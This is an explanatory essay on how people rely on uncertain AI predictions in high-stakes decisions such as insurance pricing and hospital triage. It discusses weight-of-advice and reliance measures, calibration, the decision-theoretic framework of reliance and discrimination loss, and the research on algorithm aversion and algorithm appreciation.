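# Relying less on uncertain AI predictions in high-stakes decisions: good calibration or harmful aversion?

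## What it means to rely less on an AI prediction

Many AI systems show how uncertain a prediction is by giving a range around a number or a probability next to a category. People often give a prediction less weight when they see this uncertainty than when they see the prediction alone. Researchers call this a fall in reliance, meaning that the person's final decision follows the AI's advice less closely. Relying less can be sound judgement, since an uncertain prediction may well be a poor one, but it can also mean discarding the best information available. That loss matters most when a wrong decision would cost a lot of money or harm a patient.

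Suppose a model predicts that a customer will cost a health insurer $6,000 in the coming year, with a range from $2,000 to $10,000. The underwriter, who sets the insurer's prices, would have settled halfway between the model's figure and her own if she hadn't seen the range, but now she stays close to her own. *More Than Confidence Scores* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2026) found a similar drop in reliance among 240 people who predicted health-insurance costs. Or suppose a hospital's software rates an emergency patient "not urgent" at 60% confidence. The triage nurse, who decides which patients a doctor sees first, used to go along with such ratings, but now she moves the patient up the queue.

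Judging whether either response is wise or wasteful would require knowing how far off the underwriter's own figures usually are, how often the nurse is right when she and the software disagree, how serious each kind of mistake is, and whether "60%" matches what happens to patients who get that rating.

### Measuring reliance

Most experiments on reliance borrow their design from older research on human advice. In the judge–advisor set-up, a participant (the judge) first commits to an estimate alone, then receives advice and gives a final estimate, which may be the same as the first. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes how studies of AI-assisted decisions adopted this design, with the AI as the advisor, and how their number surged around 2020.

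For numerical estimates the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the underwriter starts at $4,000, sees the model's $6,000 and settles on $5,000, she has moved $1,000 of a possible $2,000, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it outright. If she settles on $4,400 when the screen shows the wide range, the weight falls to 0.2. For an estimate, "relying less" means this drop in weight.

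Measuring reliance requires a person's first estimate, because the final estimate alone can mislead. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) makes this point about participants who end up close to a model's prediction. An underwriter who moves from $4,000 to $5,900 has gone almost all the way to the model's prediction, which gives a weight of 0.95. A colleague who starts and stays at $5,900 has a weight of 0, even though their final estimates are the same.

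When the advice is very close to the first estimate, the denominator of the weight of advice is tiny and the ratio can be extreme, so researchers usually clean the data before averaging. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a forecasting study, dropped rounds where the advice and first forecast were less than five units apart and limited all ratios to between 0 and 1. That gave a weight of advice of 0.41 for a personal AI assistant, while a weight fitted statistically across rounds with the same source was 0.55, with a confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.70. Comparing weights from different papers is therefore riskier than comparing conditions within one experiment. Averages also hide how individuals used the advice. People often keep their own estimate or copy the advice instead of blending the two, so an average of 0.4 may come from ten people who each moved 40% of the way,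 or from four who copied the model and six who ignored it.

A triage rating is a choice between options, so the nurse can't average her answer with the software's. For such choices, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines the reliance level as the probability that a person goes with the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. The measure leaves out cases where the two agree, because it is impossible to tell whether the person followed the AI or reached the same answer independently. If the nurse and the software disagree about 50 patients and she sides with the software on 40 of them, her reliance level is 80%. If she sides with it on only 30 once the confidence figures appear, her reliance level falls to 60%.

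### Trust is something else

Trust and reliance are different, though papers on this subject often use the words interchangeably. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, a review that much later work draws on, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help one reach one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, and treat reliance as a behaviour. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust an automatic system and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because the effort outweighs the benefit. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note that someone may also have little trust in a system and have to rely on it anyway.

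Questionnaires are a weak substitute for observing what people do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much participants said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its recommendation, so self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. The same paper reports negative correlations within the individual explanation conditions, which are hard to reconcile with the overall figure and are another reason not to infer behaviour from self-reports.

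*Layers of Uncertainty* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2025), an earlier abstract with the same task and number of participants as their insurance-cost experiment, reported that uncertainty lowered trust. The 2026 abstract reported that it lowered behavioural reliance. The difference between trust and reliance matters because a customer's premium changes only if the underwriter's final figure changes, whatever the underwriter thinks of the model.

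### Calibrated predictions and calibrated reliance

"Calibration" is more confusing than "trust" because authors use it to describe both models and the people who use them. A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies across many cases. For example, the predicted event should happen in about 70% of the cases to which the model gives a 70% probability. As *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) explains, a patient's predicted risk is the probability of the event among people who share that patient's values on the model's input variables. It doesn't account for other ways the patient may differ from those people.

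Calibrated reliance is a property of the person. It rises and falls with how much better the AI is than the person's own judgement in the case at hand. (Lee and See have a further usage, in which calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do.)

A perfectly calibrated model can still be a bad one to follow. Suppose triage software rates 100 patients "not urgent" at 60% confidence, and exactly 60 of them are non-urgent, so the stated confidence is correct. Two nurses each see all 100 patients and each dispute 40 of the ratings. Nurse A disputes a rating when she sees a sign the software has no input for, such as a grey face or laboured breathing, while Nurse B disputes ratings more or less at random.

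| | "Not urgent" is correct, among the 60 ratings she accepts | "Not urgent" is correct, among the 40 she disputes | Patients sorted correctly if she defers to the software | Patients sorted correctly if she overrules it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse A | 50 | 10 | 60 | 80 |
| Nurse B | 36 | 24 | 60 | 52 |

Nurse A would make 20 fewer correct decisions in every 100 by deferring to the model, while Nurse B makes eight fewer by overruling it. The same model, equally calibrated and equally unsure, advises both nurses, and if both overrule it every time they disagree with it, both have a reliance level of zero. This count gives a missed emergency and a needless rush equal weight, which a real hospital would not do, but weighting them differently would only add another quantity that the confidence figure doesn't include.

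In an even simpler case, a model predicts the hospital's average rate of emergencies for every patient. If 15% of arrivals are urgent, it gives each patient a 15% chance of being urgent. These predictions are perfectly calibrated but don't help staff decide whom to see first.

A miscalibrated model can still be useful. Suppose a cost model predicts $1,000 too little for every customer but otherwise separates cheap customers from expensive ones very well. An underwriter who has noticed this starts with an estimate of $4,000, sees the model's prediction of $5,000, adds the missing $1,000 and settles on $6,000. She has used the model very well, but her weight of advice is 2, because she moved twice the distance to the advice, and a researcher who caps ratios at 1 would record her as having simply copied the model. Similarly, a nurse who has learned that events the software rates as 90% likely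 happen about 70% of the time can read "90%" as 70% and lose very little.

### Judging a fall in reliance

The main difficulty, as the two nurses show, is that we can't tell from a person's behaviour alone whether they are right to rely less on an AI. That depends on how the AI's advice compares with whatever they would have used instead. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, makes the general point that calibration cannot be inferred from use, acceptance or delegation alone.

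A model's uncertainty is a reason to fall back on one's own judgment only if that judgment is better than the model's. *When Does Uncertainty Matter?* (2020) gives the example of Alice, who wants to sell her car and has a model's prediction of $20,000. If she knew that the model was highly certain, it might be rational to defer to it. But even if the model is uncertain, her own estimate could be worse, since she may know very little about used cars. The underwriter is in a similar position. The model's figure comes with a range of $8,000 and hers comes without one, but that doesn't make hers more precise. If her first estimates typically miss by $3,000 and the model's by $2,000, then reducing the model's weight from 0.5 to 0.2 moves her towards the less accurate estimate.

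No single weight is correct in every case, either. Much of the research on advice treats any weight below 0.5 (an equal average of the advice and one's own estimate) as a sign that people favour their own views. *Context of advice* objects that equal weighting is right only when the advice is exactly as reliable as the first estimate. It cites an experiment by Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt in which the "advice" came from a random number generator, so any weight above zero was too much. If the adviser is an expert, 0.5 may be too little.

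Relying less on an AI can also improve the decisions of someone who gave it too much weight, but will usually worsen those of someone who already gave it too little. The evidence is mixed on whether people start out relying too much or too little. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which covers 129 datasets and 17,296 people, found that people moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality and 48% when it suggested high quality. The pooled studies concern advice in general, and the figures suggest that people hold on to their own estimates even when the adviser looks good. But Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2026) found that people forecasting stock prices paid the most for algorithmic advice and relied on it as heavily as on experts' advice, although it performed no better than the alternatives.

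### Two readings of the same fall

Those who fear blind acceptance of AI errors see a fall in reliance as a sign that a warning has worked. Lee and See recount how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a malfunctioning navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Experiments show that people can be slow to notice a bad adviser. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot that argued for an assigned answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot with a record of good advice persuaded them 67% of the time and one with a record of bad advice 21%. Without that feedback, the chatbot that had been wrong every time still persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that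 had been right. People tend to be unsure about questions like these, so participants had little basis for judging the chatbot's answers, but the same is true of many people who ask an AI for advice.

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants read transcripts from a game show and tried to tell lies from truth. When they used a low-quality AI without knowing its quality, they did worse than they would have done alone. Their performance recovered once the researchers disclosed the AI's quality, presumably because participants stopped relying on it. This suggests that information that leads people to rely less on an AI can improve their decisions.

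Relying less on an AI can also mean rejecting good advice and losing its benefits. Lee and See give the example of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined the gains the controllers could have brought. Guo and colleagues note that in many studies a human with an AI does worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people overrule it too often. If people already give their own estimates too much weight, an honest statement of the AI's uncertainty gives them another reason to do so, and they lose more the better the model is. This worry led to research on "algorithm aversion", which in one common sense means rejecting algorithmic advice that is known to be better than the alternative. Irlenbusch cautions, however, that some resistance to AI is a principled objection about agency or dignity rather than a mistake about accuracy.

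Both camps can cite the same experiments. Guo and colleagues observe that when a human-AI team does worse than the AI alone, researchers often find that most of the loss came from people accepting wrong recommendations. Judged by the overall score, these people relied on the AI too little, since always following it would have scored higher, but judged by the count of individual errors, they relied on it too much. Which diagnosis is right depends on how one defines appropriate reliance.

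The effect of relying less also depends on which cases it affects. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) cites evidence that visible uncertainty can selectively reduce reliance on flawed advice, and that visible conflict between separate systems can produce indiscriminate scepticism. In a selective reduction, people rely less on the AI only where their own judgment is better, while in a blanket reduction they rely less on it everywhere. The nurse whose reliance level fell from 80% to 60% stopped following the software on 10 of 50 disputed patients. We can assume the software was right about 28 of the 40 patients on whom she used to follow it, and wrong about 12. If all 10 reversals are among those 12, she sorts 10 more patients correctly than before. If she instead reverses a quarter of each group, she corrects three errors and introduces seven, though her reliance level is still 60%.

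## Appropriate reliance as the standard of comparison

Most researchers define appropriate reliance by how each case turns out. A person relies appropriately if she follows the AI when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice counts as over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice counts as under-reliance. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used this definition unchanged, and another ten used a refinement from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023).

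The refinement takes account of the person's first answer. Like the reliance level, it leaves out cases in which that answer and the advice agree. It consists of two ratios:

relative AI reliance = (cases where the person was wrong, the AI was right and the person switched) / (all cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right)

relative self-reliance = (cases where the person was right, the AI was wrong and the person didn't switch) / (all cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong)

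A perfect score is 1 on both measures. Schemmer and colleagues expect nobody to reach it in practice, because some AI errors follow no pattern that a person could spot.

In their own experiment, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, saw an AI's verdict and could then change their answer. Among those who saw the verdict without an explanation, relative AI reliance was 29.59% and relative self-reliance was 71.87%. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that participants were good at rejecting wrong advice but relied too little on correct advice. The figures also support the simpler interpretation that participants seldom changed their answers and could hardly tell good advice from bad. They switched in about 30% of the cases where the AI was right and they were wrong, and in about 28% of the cases where the AI was wrong and they were right.

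If a person switches at random, her two ratios add up to 1 however often she switches, so only a sum above 1 suggests that she can tell when to switch. The sum here was 1.01, and it was 1.08 among participants who also saw which words had influenced the AI.

It isn't clear that these participants relied too little, either. The AI was 86% accurate, but the researchers picked the reviews so that it was wrong about half of those each person saw. Participants were right 55.5% of the time on their own, so they would have done slightly better by ignoring the AI than by always following it. They couldn't have known this, since the researchers gave them no accuracy figure.

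### The trouble with grading by outcome

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) objects that nobody can apply the outcome definition at the time of the decision. Fok and Weld ask whether it was "inappropriate" to see the best doctor in the world if the treatment happens to go badly. They also describe two loan applications with identical details. An AI predicts that both borrowers will repay, but one defaults. By the outcome definition, the loan officer should have followed the AI's prediction on one application and rejected it on the other, though the officer had no way to tell them apart.

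Fok and Weld propose judging reliance by the person's strategy instead of the outcome. Reliance is appropriate if she accepts the AI's recommendation when she can expect the AI to do better than she would, and rejects it otherwise. If she is right 60% of the time and the AI is right 99.999% of the time, she should follow the AI when she is unsure, and doing so is still appropriate in the rare case where the AI is wrong.

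Outcome grading also leaves out how good the person's own judgment is. In another of their examples, Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 categories. Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. The AI they use is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let both of them always recognise its correct answers. They accept those and solve the rest themselves. Avery ends up with 82% correct and Blake with 55%, yet both have near-perfect outcome-graded reliance.

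### A hundred disagreements

Suppose the triage nurse and her software disagree about whether each of 100 patients needs a doctor within the hour. The answer is yes or no, so one of them must be right each time. Both kinds of error again count equally. The software was right for 48 of the 60 patients it rated with high confidence and 16 of the 40 it rated with low confidence.

| What the nurse does | Reliance level | Correct, of 60 high-confidence cases | Correct, of 40 low-confidence cases | Total correct |
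|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the software | 100% | 48 | 16 | 64 |
| Never follows it | 0% | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| Follows it only at high confidence | 60% | 48 | 24 | 72 |
| Follows it in 60% of cases, at random | 60% | 33.6 | 19.2 | 52.8 |

Suppose her reliance level drops from 100% to 60% when the software's confidence levels appear on her screen. If she overrules only the 40 low-confidence ratings, her score rises from 64 to 72. If she becomes warier in general and overrules 40 ratings at random, her score falls to 52.8 on average.

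The scores differ because she overrules different ratings. When she overrules the 40 low-confidence ratings, she is right for 24 patients and the software would have been right for 16, so she gains eight correct decisions. When she overrules 40 ratings at random, she is right for 14.4 patients on average and the software would have been right for 25.6, so she loses 11.2 correct decisions. When the question is yes/no and both kinds of error are equally bad, relying less on the AI improves her decisions only if she is right in more than half of the cases where she stops following it.

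A selective reduction in reliance can go too far and still be an improvement. Each high-confidence rating she overrules means 0.6 fewer correct decisions on average, so she could overrule 13 of them as well as the low-confidence ones and still expect slightly more correct decisions than before.

Grading by outcome makes even the best policy in the table look flawed. The nurse who gets 72 right accepts 12 wrong ratings and rejects 16 correct ones, which gives her a relative AI reliance of 75% and a relative self-reliance of 67%. Those 28 decisions count as over-reliance or under-reliance, though nobody who knew only the confidence levels could expect to do better.

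By the same arithmetic, one person can seem to rely on the software both too much and too little, as in the conflicting diagnoses described earlier. Suppose the nurse follows the software in 80% of the disputes, chosen at random. She gets 58.4 right on average, fewer than if she had always followed it, which suggests she relies on it too little. Yet 28.8 of her 41.6 errors come from accepting wrong ratings, which suggests she relies on it too much. Guo and colleagues built their framework to resolve this kind of contradiction.

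### Separating how often from which cases

This approach comes from statistical decision theory, which judges a decision by its expected payoff given what is known. It compares the real person with an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, and must choose one of the two answers. This decision-maker knows how often each answer is right in cases that look like this one, and what each result is worth.

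Write y for the true answer, y_H for the person's own answer, y_AI for the AI's answer and a for the final decision. S is the payoff, E means the expected value, and v stands for everything the decision-maker can see about the case. In these symbols, the reliance level is

γ = Pr(a = y_AI | y_AI ≠ y_H)

The **rational baseline** is the better of two fixed policies, always using one's own answer or always using the AI's:

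R₀ = max{ E[S(y_H, y)], E[S(y_AI, y)] }

For the nurse's 100 disputes this is 64. (Patients on whom she and the software agree add the same amount to every policy's score, so we can leave them out.)

The **rational benchmark** is what the decision-maker can expect by choosing the better answer case by case:

R = E[ max{ E[S(y_H, y) | v], E[S(y_AI, y) | v] } ]

If the confidence level is the only useful information about a case, this is 72. The appropriate reliance level is the decision-maker's own, here 60%. A person above that level over-relies, and a person below it under-relies.

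The **value of complementation** is Δ = R − R₀, which is 8 in the example. It is the most that anyone could gain from having both the nurse and the software instead of only the better of the two.

To find out where a real person loses points, Guo and colleagues add another imaginary figure, who must follow the AI exactly as often as the real person does but chooses the cases perfectly. She ranks the disagreements by how much better the AI is expected to be, and follows it from the top of the list until she has used up her quota. Call her score Rₘ and the real person's score B. Then

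reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / Δ

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / Δ

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. The nurse who follows 60% of the ratings at random has no reliance loss, since 60% is the right level. Her discrimination loss is (72 − 52.8) / 8 = 2.4, so she loses 2.4 times as much as she could have gained by combining her judgment with the software's ratings.

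The nurse who follows 80% at random does over-rely. Someone who followed the software equally often but chose perfectly when to do so would get 68 right, so her reliance loss is (72 − 68) / 8 = 0.5 and her discrimination loss is (68 − 58.4) / 8 = 1.2. A hospital that saw only the over-reliance might urge her to follow the software less often. If she cut back to the "appropriate" 60% but still chose at random, her score would fall from 58.4 to 52.8.

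Guo and colleagues measure losses by payoff because the distance from the ideal reliance level can be misleading. If the person and the AI are both guessing, every reliance level between 0% and 100% does equally badly, so being far from the ideal level doesn't reduce the person's payoff.

Sometimes the appropriate level of reliance is 100%. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if an AI's errors are random, nobody can pick them out, so a person should always follow the AI when it is better on average and never when it is worse. In that case Δ is zero. Their definition of appropriate reliance doesn't fit this case well, because it requires the human–AI team to do better than either the human or the AI alone. A person who always followed a far better AI would only match its performance, so she would not meet the definition even if her policy was wise.

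### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to data from three published experiments.

Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with varying amounts of help from an AI. Participants performed best when they saw the AI's prediction along with its accuracy. But in the reanalysis, always following the AI would have beaten the participants in every condition, and the rational benchmark was barely higher than that. The AI was so much better than the participants that their judgment could add almost nothing. This made the task a poor test of whether humans and AI can complement each other, and it means that relying less on the AI would have helped in very few cases. The framework also suggests why the accuracy figure was useful. Participants who saw it had about the same reliance loss as those who saw a heatmap of influential words, but a smaller discrimination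 loss.

Bansal and colleagues gave people law-school admission questions and an AI about as accurate as they were. The teams did better than either the people or the AI alone, but explaining the AI's answers did not improve their results further, and the researchers suspected that the explanations had made people rely on it too much. Guo and colleagues confirm that participants followed the AI more often than they should have. But this lowered their performance very little, and most of their loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. A general warning to trust the AI less would therefore not have addressed the main problem.

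Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction from the start, while others made their own prediction first. The original analysis showed no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. When Guo and colleagues reanalyzed the data, they found that people who predicted first relied on the AI at closer to the appropriate level, and so had a smaller reliance loss, but had a slightly larger discrimination loss. They conclude that predicting first can bring people's overall reliance closer to the appropriate level without necessarily helping them recognize when the AI's prediction is better than their own.

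### Following more without choosing better

An intervention can also raise accuracy simply by making people follow a good AI more often. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, set out the arithmetic for yes/no decisions. Final accuracy is the share of cases in which the person follows correct advice plus the share in which she overrides wrong advice. If she follows a fraction A of the recommendations regardless of whether they are right, and the AI is right with probability p, then

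final accuracy = A × p + (1 − A) × (1 − p)

This accuracy rises with A whenever p is above one half. With p = 0.64, as in the nurse's disputes, raising A from 0.6 to 0.8 increases accuracy from 52.8% to 58.4%, though she has become no better at spotting errors. *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*, an earlier version of the work, notes that two interventions can produce the same gain in accuracy even though one makes people follow the AI more and the other less.

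*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports such an effect. Adding explanations to the AI's advice increased outcome-graded "appropriate reliance" by 2.1 percentage points when participants saw one combined recommendation and by 3.8 points when they saw separate advice for each type of input. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on how often they followed the AI did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice. The paper warns against taking the increase as evidence that explanations help people tell good advice from bad.

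Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance make such shifts easier to see because they tend to move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), relative AI reliance was 0.3% to 32.9% higher among participants whose explanations included examples than among those whose explanations only highlighted features of the case. Their relative self-reliance was 1.0% to 24.6% lower than among participants who saw no explanation. The ranges are wide and the comparison groups differ, but the results are consistent with examples making the advice more persuasive whether or not it was right.

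Comparing results across studies is harder still, because researchers don't agree on the labels. Raees and Papangelis describe an approach, used in two of their 22 studies, that measures how far the AI dominates the person's decisions. If a person starts with a wrong answer and switches to the AI's correct one, this counts as "appropriate reliance" under the usual definition but "beneficial over-reliance" under the dominance approach. In addition, 20 of the 22 studies tested people with no special knowledge of the task, and seven simulated the AI.

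### Objections to the standard

The decision-theoretic standard requires knowing the value of each outcome and how often the person and the AI are right. An experimenter can set the payoffs and record every answer. A hospital would have to decide how many unnecessary emergency responses are as bad as one missed emergency. It would also need to know what happened to the patients about whom the nurse and the software disagreed, and often nobody has collected that information.

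The outcome definition has the same problem, though less visibly, because counting errors without weighting them assumes that all errors are equally harmful. Judging a particular fall in reliance also takes much less information than calculating the full benchmark. The hospital needs only the cases in which the nurse stopped following the software, and a record of who was right in each. A few dozen cases could be enough to distinguish the selective nurse from the indiscriminate one, though not to measure either nurse's losses precisely.

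A harder problem is what to assume the person knew. The rational decision-maker knows how accurate the AI is, but the participants in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment didn't, so any shortfall from the benchmark may partly reflect missing information rather than bad judgment. Guo and colleagues suggest telling people the AI's accuracy if they lack that information, and improving incentives or displays if they have it but don't use it. They also note that discrimination loss may come from misjudging the AI or from misjudging oneself, which their framework can't separate.

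The framework also treats advice as something to accept or reject, which doesn't suit the underwriter's numerical estimates. If she estimates $4,000, the model predicts $6,000 and the customer costs $5,000, either figure is off by $1,000, while their average is exactly right. A benchmark that allowed only the two original figures would therefore be too low. Guo and colleagues leave the extension to numerical estimates for future work, so the formulas for the two losses don't yet apply to the underwriter. The general principle of choosing the weight that gives the best expected result still does.

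Guo and colleagues use the rational decision-maker's performance as an upper limit, and falling short of it isn't in itself a failing. This answers one possible objection, that the standard is too high because no nurse can work out the exact probability that the software is right about each patient. A person could also follow the best policy in the nurse's example, since it only requires her to notice whether the software's confidence is high or low.

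The objection applies more strongly to the reanalyses. When every case is different, as with hotel reviews, the data can't show how often the AI is right about "cases like this one", because there is only one such case. The main results use what happened in the experiment as the true probabilities, so the decision-maker can end up knowing in hindsight which answer was right, which again amounts to grading decisions by their outcomes. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this method overestimates the benchmark. They repeated the analysis after grouping similar cases, which gives an underestimate, and report that their conclusions held. The findings about which loss was larger are therefore more credible than any exact figure for its size.

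Expected performance may not be the only thing that matters. Schemmer and colleagues mention that people who make high-stakes decisions have a duty of oversight, and that it matters morally whether AI advice led them into an error or they would have made it anyway. A standard based only on results would treat those two errors alike.

### Rare outcomes

In many experiments, participants see roughly equal numbers of correct and incorrect recommendations, while serious illnesses are rare in most clinics. Rarity alone can change how much a person should rely on an AI. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning et al., 2025) gives a well-known example from breast-cancer screening. In this example, 1% of the women screened have cancer, and a mammogram detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. Out of 1,000 women, eight with cancer and 99 without it will test positive,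 so only about 7% of positive results are correct.

Suppose an AI has the same error rates, and a doctor without it would have judged all 1,000 women to be healthy. The two disagree about the 107 women whom the AI flags, and the AI is right about eight of them. If a missed cancer and a false alarm were equally bad, the doctor should never follow the AI. Screening programmes follow up positive results because a missed cancer is worse. If half of the 1,000 women had cancer, the same AI would flag 450 of them and be right about 400, and a doctor who still judged them all healthy should always follow it. An experiment with equal numbers of sick and healthy patients therefore can't show how far doctors should rely on the same AI in a screening clinic.

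von Felten and colleagues tested how people respond to an AI that over-predicts a rare disease. They asked 46 people to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, first alone and then with an AI's advice. The instructions described dengue as "very rare" in Europe. One AI had learned from equal numbers of each disease, while the other had learned mostly from dengue cases and tended to over-diagnose it. Each participant saw 60 cases from each AI, of which the AI got 30 right and 30 wrong.

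With the balanced AI, average relative AI reliance was 0.55 and relative self-reliance was 0.58. With the skewed AI, they were 0.12 and 0.75. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the bias and stopped relying on the AI even when it was right. But general mistrust can't be the whole explanation, because the two ratios would then add up to about 1, and they add up to 0.87. Participants who were wrong accepted correct advice 12% of the time, while those who were right abandoned their answer for wrong advice 25% of the time.

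The choice of cases may partly explain this. The set from the skewed AI contained far more dengue cases than the instructions implied. A participant who believed dengue was "very rare" had good reason to doubt a diagnosis of it, but the measure counted that doubt as under-reliance whenever the patient had dengue.

The experiment also casts doubt on the first answers that these measures depend on. As participants worked through the skewed AI's cases, they chose dengue more and more often before seeing its advice for each patient. The AI had apparently influenced their supposedly independent judgment. If a person's first answers drift towards the AI's, the two disagree less often, and the reliance level excludes the cases in which the AI has influenced her most. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that starting from an independent first answer is also unrealistic for many jobs, because people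 often see the AI's recommendation before forming their own view.

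## Algorithm aversion and when turning down advice is a bias

People may rely too little on an AI for reasons other than prejudice against it. A triage nurse who overrules good software may not know how good it is, may dislike taking advice from a computer, or may want the hospital to see that she can think for herself. Researchers have used the term "algorithm aversion" for all of these. Only some of them are mistakes, and showing her the software's accuracy would help with the first but probably not the others.

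### Three definitions and how to test them

In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) collected two dozen definitions of algorithm aversion from the literature, most of which express one of three ideas.

| Algorithm aversion means | A test that could show it | Irrational by definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting an algorithm known to be better | Tell people how often the algorithm and the human succeed, pay them for success and let them choose | Yes, if the payoff is all they care about |
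| Losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after the same error | Show people the same error by each and compare how far their confidence falls | No |
| Discounting advice because it comes from an algorithm | Give everyone identical advice and change only the label | No |

Filiz and colleagues use the first definition. They count someone as averse only if that person rejects the algorithm despite clearly knowing that doing so lowers their expected payoff. In their experiment, participants knew that the algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the human expert 60%, so choosing the expert always counted as aversion. Few refusals outside a laboratory would qualify, because people rarely have both success rates to compare.

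Losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person can be reasonable. Suppose a nurse has seen a colleague get 900 of 1,000 ratings right and new software get nine of ten right. If each now makes one mistake, the colleague's record is still 90% to the nearest percentage point, while the software's falls from 90% to 82%. The nurse should lose more confidence in the software because she knew less about it. An algorithm's error can also be more informative than a person's, because the software will usually repeat it for every similar patient, whereas a colleague who was tired that day may not.

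The stated source of advice is information too. If the nurse knows only that one adviser is a doctor and the other a computer program, she has to guess their quality from that. Her guess may be wrong, but guessing isn't a bias. The case for calling her biased is much stronger if she has good evidence that both are equally accurate and still gives the program's advice less weight.

A person can be averse to algorithms under one definition and not under another. An underwriter might give a weight of 0.2 to a pricing model she knows is better than she is, and the same weight to a colleague who is as good as the model. She is discarding useful advice from the model, but not because it comes from an algorithm. She would need to give more weight to advice from any source, and a campaign to make her like algorithms wouldn't address that.

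### Aversion after errors, appreciation without them

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey popularized the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015. In five studies, participants first saw forecasts by a statistical model, by a human, by both or by neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's future forecasts or the human's. Those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the human. The researchers attributed this to people losing confidence more quickly in an algorithm than in a human when both make the same mistake.

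Four years later Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite tendency, which they called algorithm appreciation. In the judge–advisor set-up, participants all received the same advice, but some believed it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. On average, they gave the advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. This preference weakened when participants chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did and were less accurate as a result.

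These results conflict much less than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that other researchers cite the 2015 paper as evidence of how often people use algorithms in general, although it is about what people do after seeing an algorithm err. Suppose someone gives algorithmic advice a weight of 0.45 and human advice 0.30, then lowers these to 0.25 and 0.28 after seeing each adviser make an error. She would show appreciation in an experiment that measured the weights before the errors and aversion in one that measured them afterward.

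People's willingness to take an AI's advice also varies by domain, according to research by Longoni and Cian cited in *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026). That paper's brief review of the literature notes that experimenters typically fix the algorithm's behaviour in advance and present its advice as a number or a short recommendation. People can ask a conversational assistant to explain or reconsider its advice, so results from these experiments may not apply to such assistants.

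In the 2015 study, the faster loss of confidence in the model might not show a bias, for the reasons given above. The final choice of the human over the model is harder to defend for participants who had watched the model beat the human, because that record already included the model's errors. If the record was long enough to be reliable, those who chose the human should have expected to earn less.

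*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) warns that algorithm appreciation can become over-reliance when people defer to an algorithm despite knowing something relevant that contradicts it. Professional forecasters may have such knowledge more often than laypeople, which would justify giving the advice somewhat less weight, but in Logg and colleagues' experiments they discounted it too much.

### Beliefs about ability and plain dislike

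A person may mark down an algorithm's work because she thinks algorithms are less able, or because she doesn't like dealing with them. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, builds a model to separate the two. An evaluator sees a piece of work, knows whether a human or an algorithm produced it and forms a rough impression of its quality. She combines this impression with what she already believed about humans or algorithms in general. If a human's work and an algorithm's work make the same impression on her, her ratings still differ by

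gap = [τ_q / (τ_q + τ_η)] × (μ_H − μ_A) + (c_A − c_H)

Here μ_H and μ_A are the average quality she expects from humans and from algorithms, and c_H and c_A measure how much she dislikes approving work by each. τ_q is the precision of her prior expectation, and τ_η is the precision of her impression. Her prior beliefs matter less when her impression is more precise.

Suppose she expects humans' work to be 10 points better than an algorithm's on a 100-point scale, and her dislike of approving an algorithm's work has the same effect as a two-point drop in quality. If her impression is exactly as precise as her prior expectation, the gap is 0.5 × 10 + 2 = 7 points. If it is nine times as precise, the gap shrinks to 0.1 × 10 + 2 = 3. If she can see the quality perfectly, only the two points of dislike remain. Better evidence therefore shrinks only the part of the gap that comes from her beliefs.

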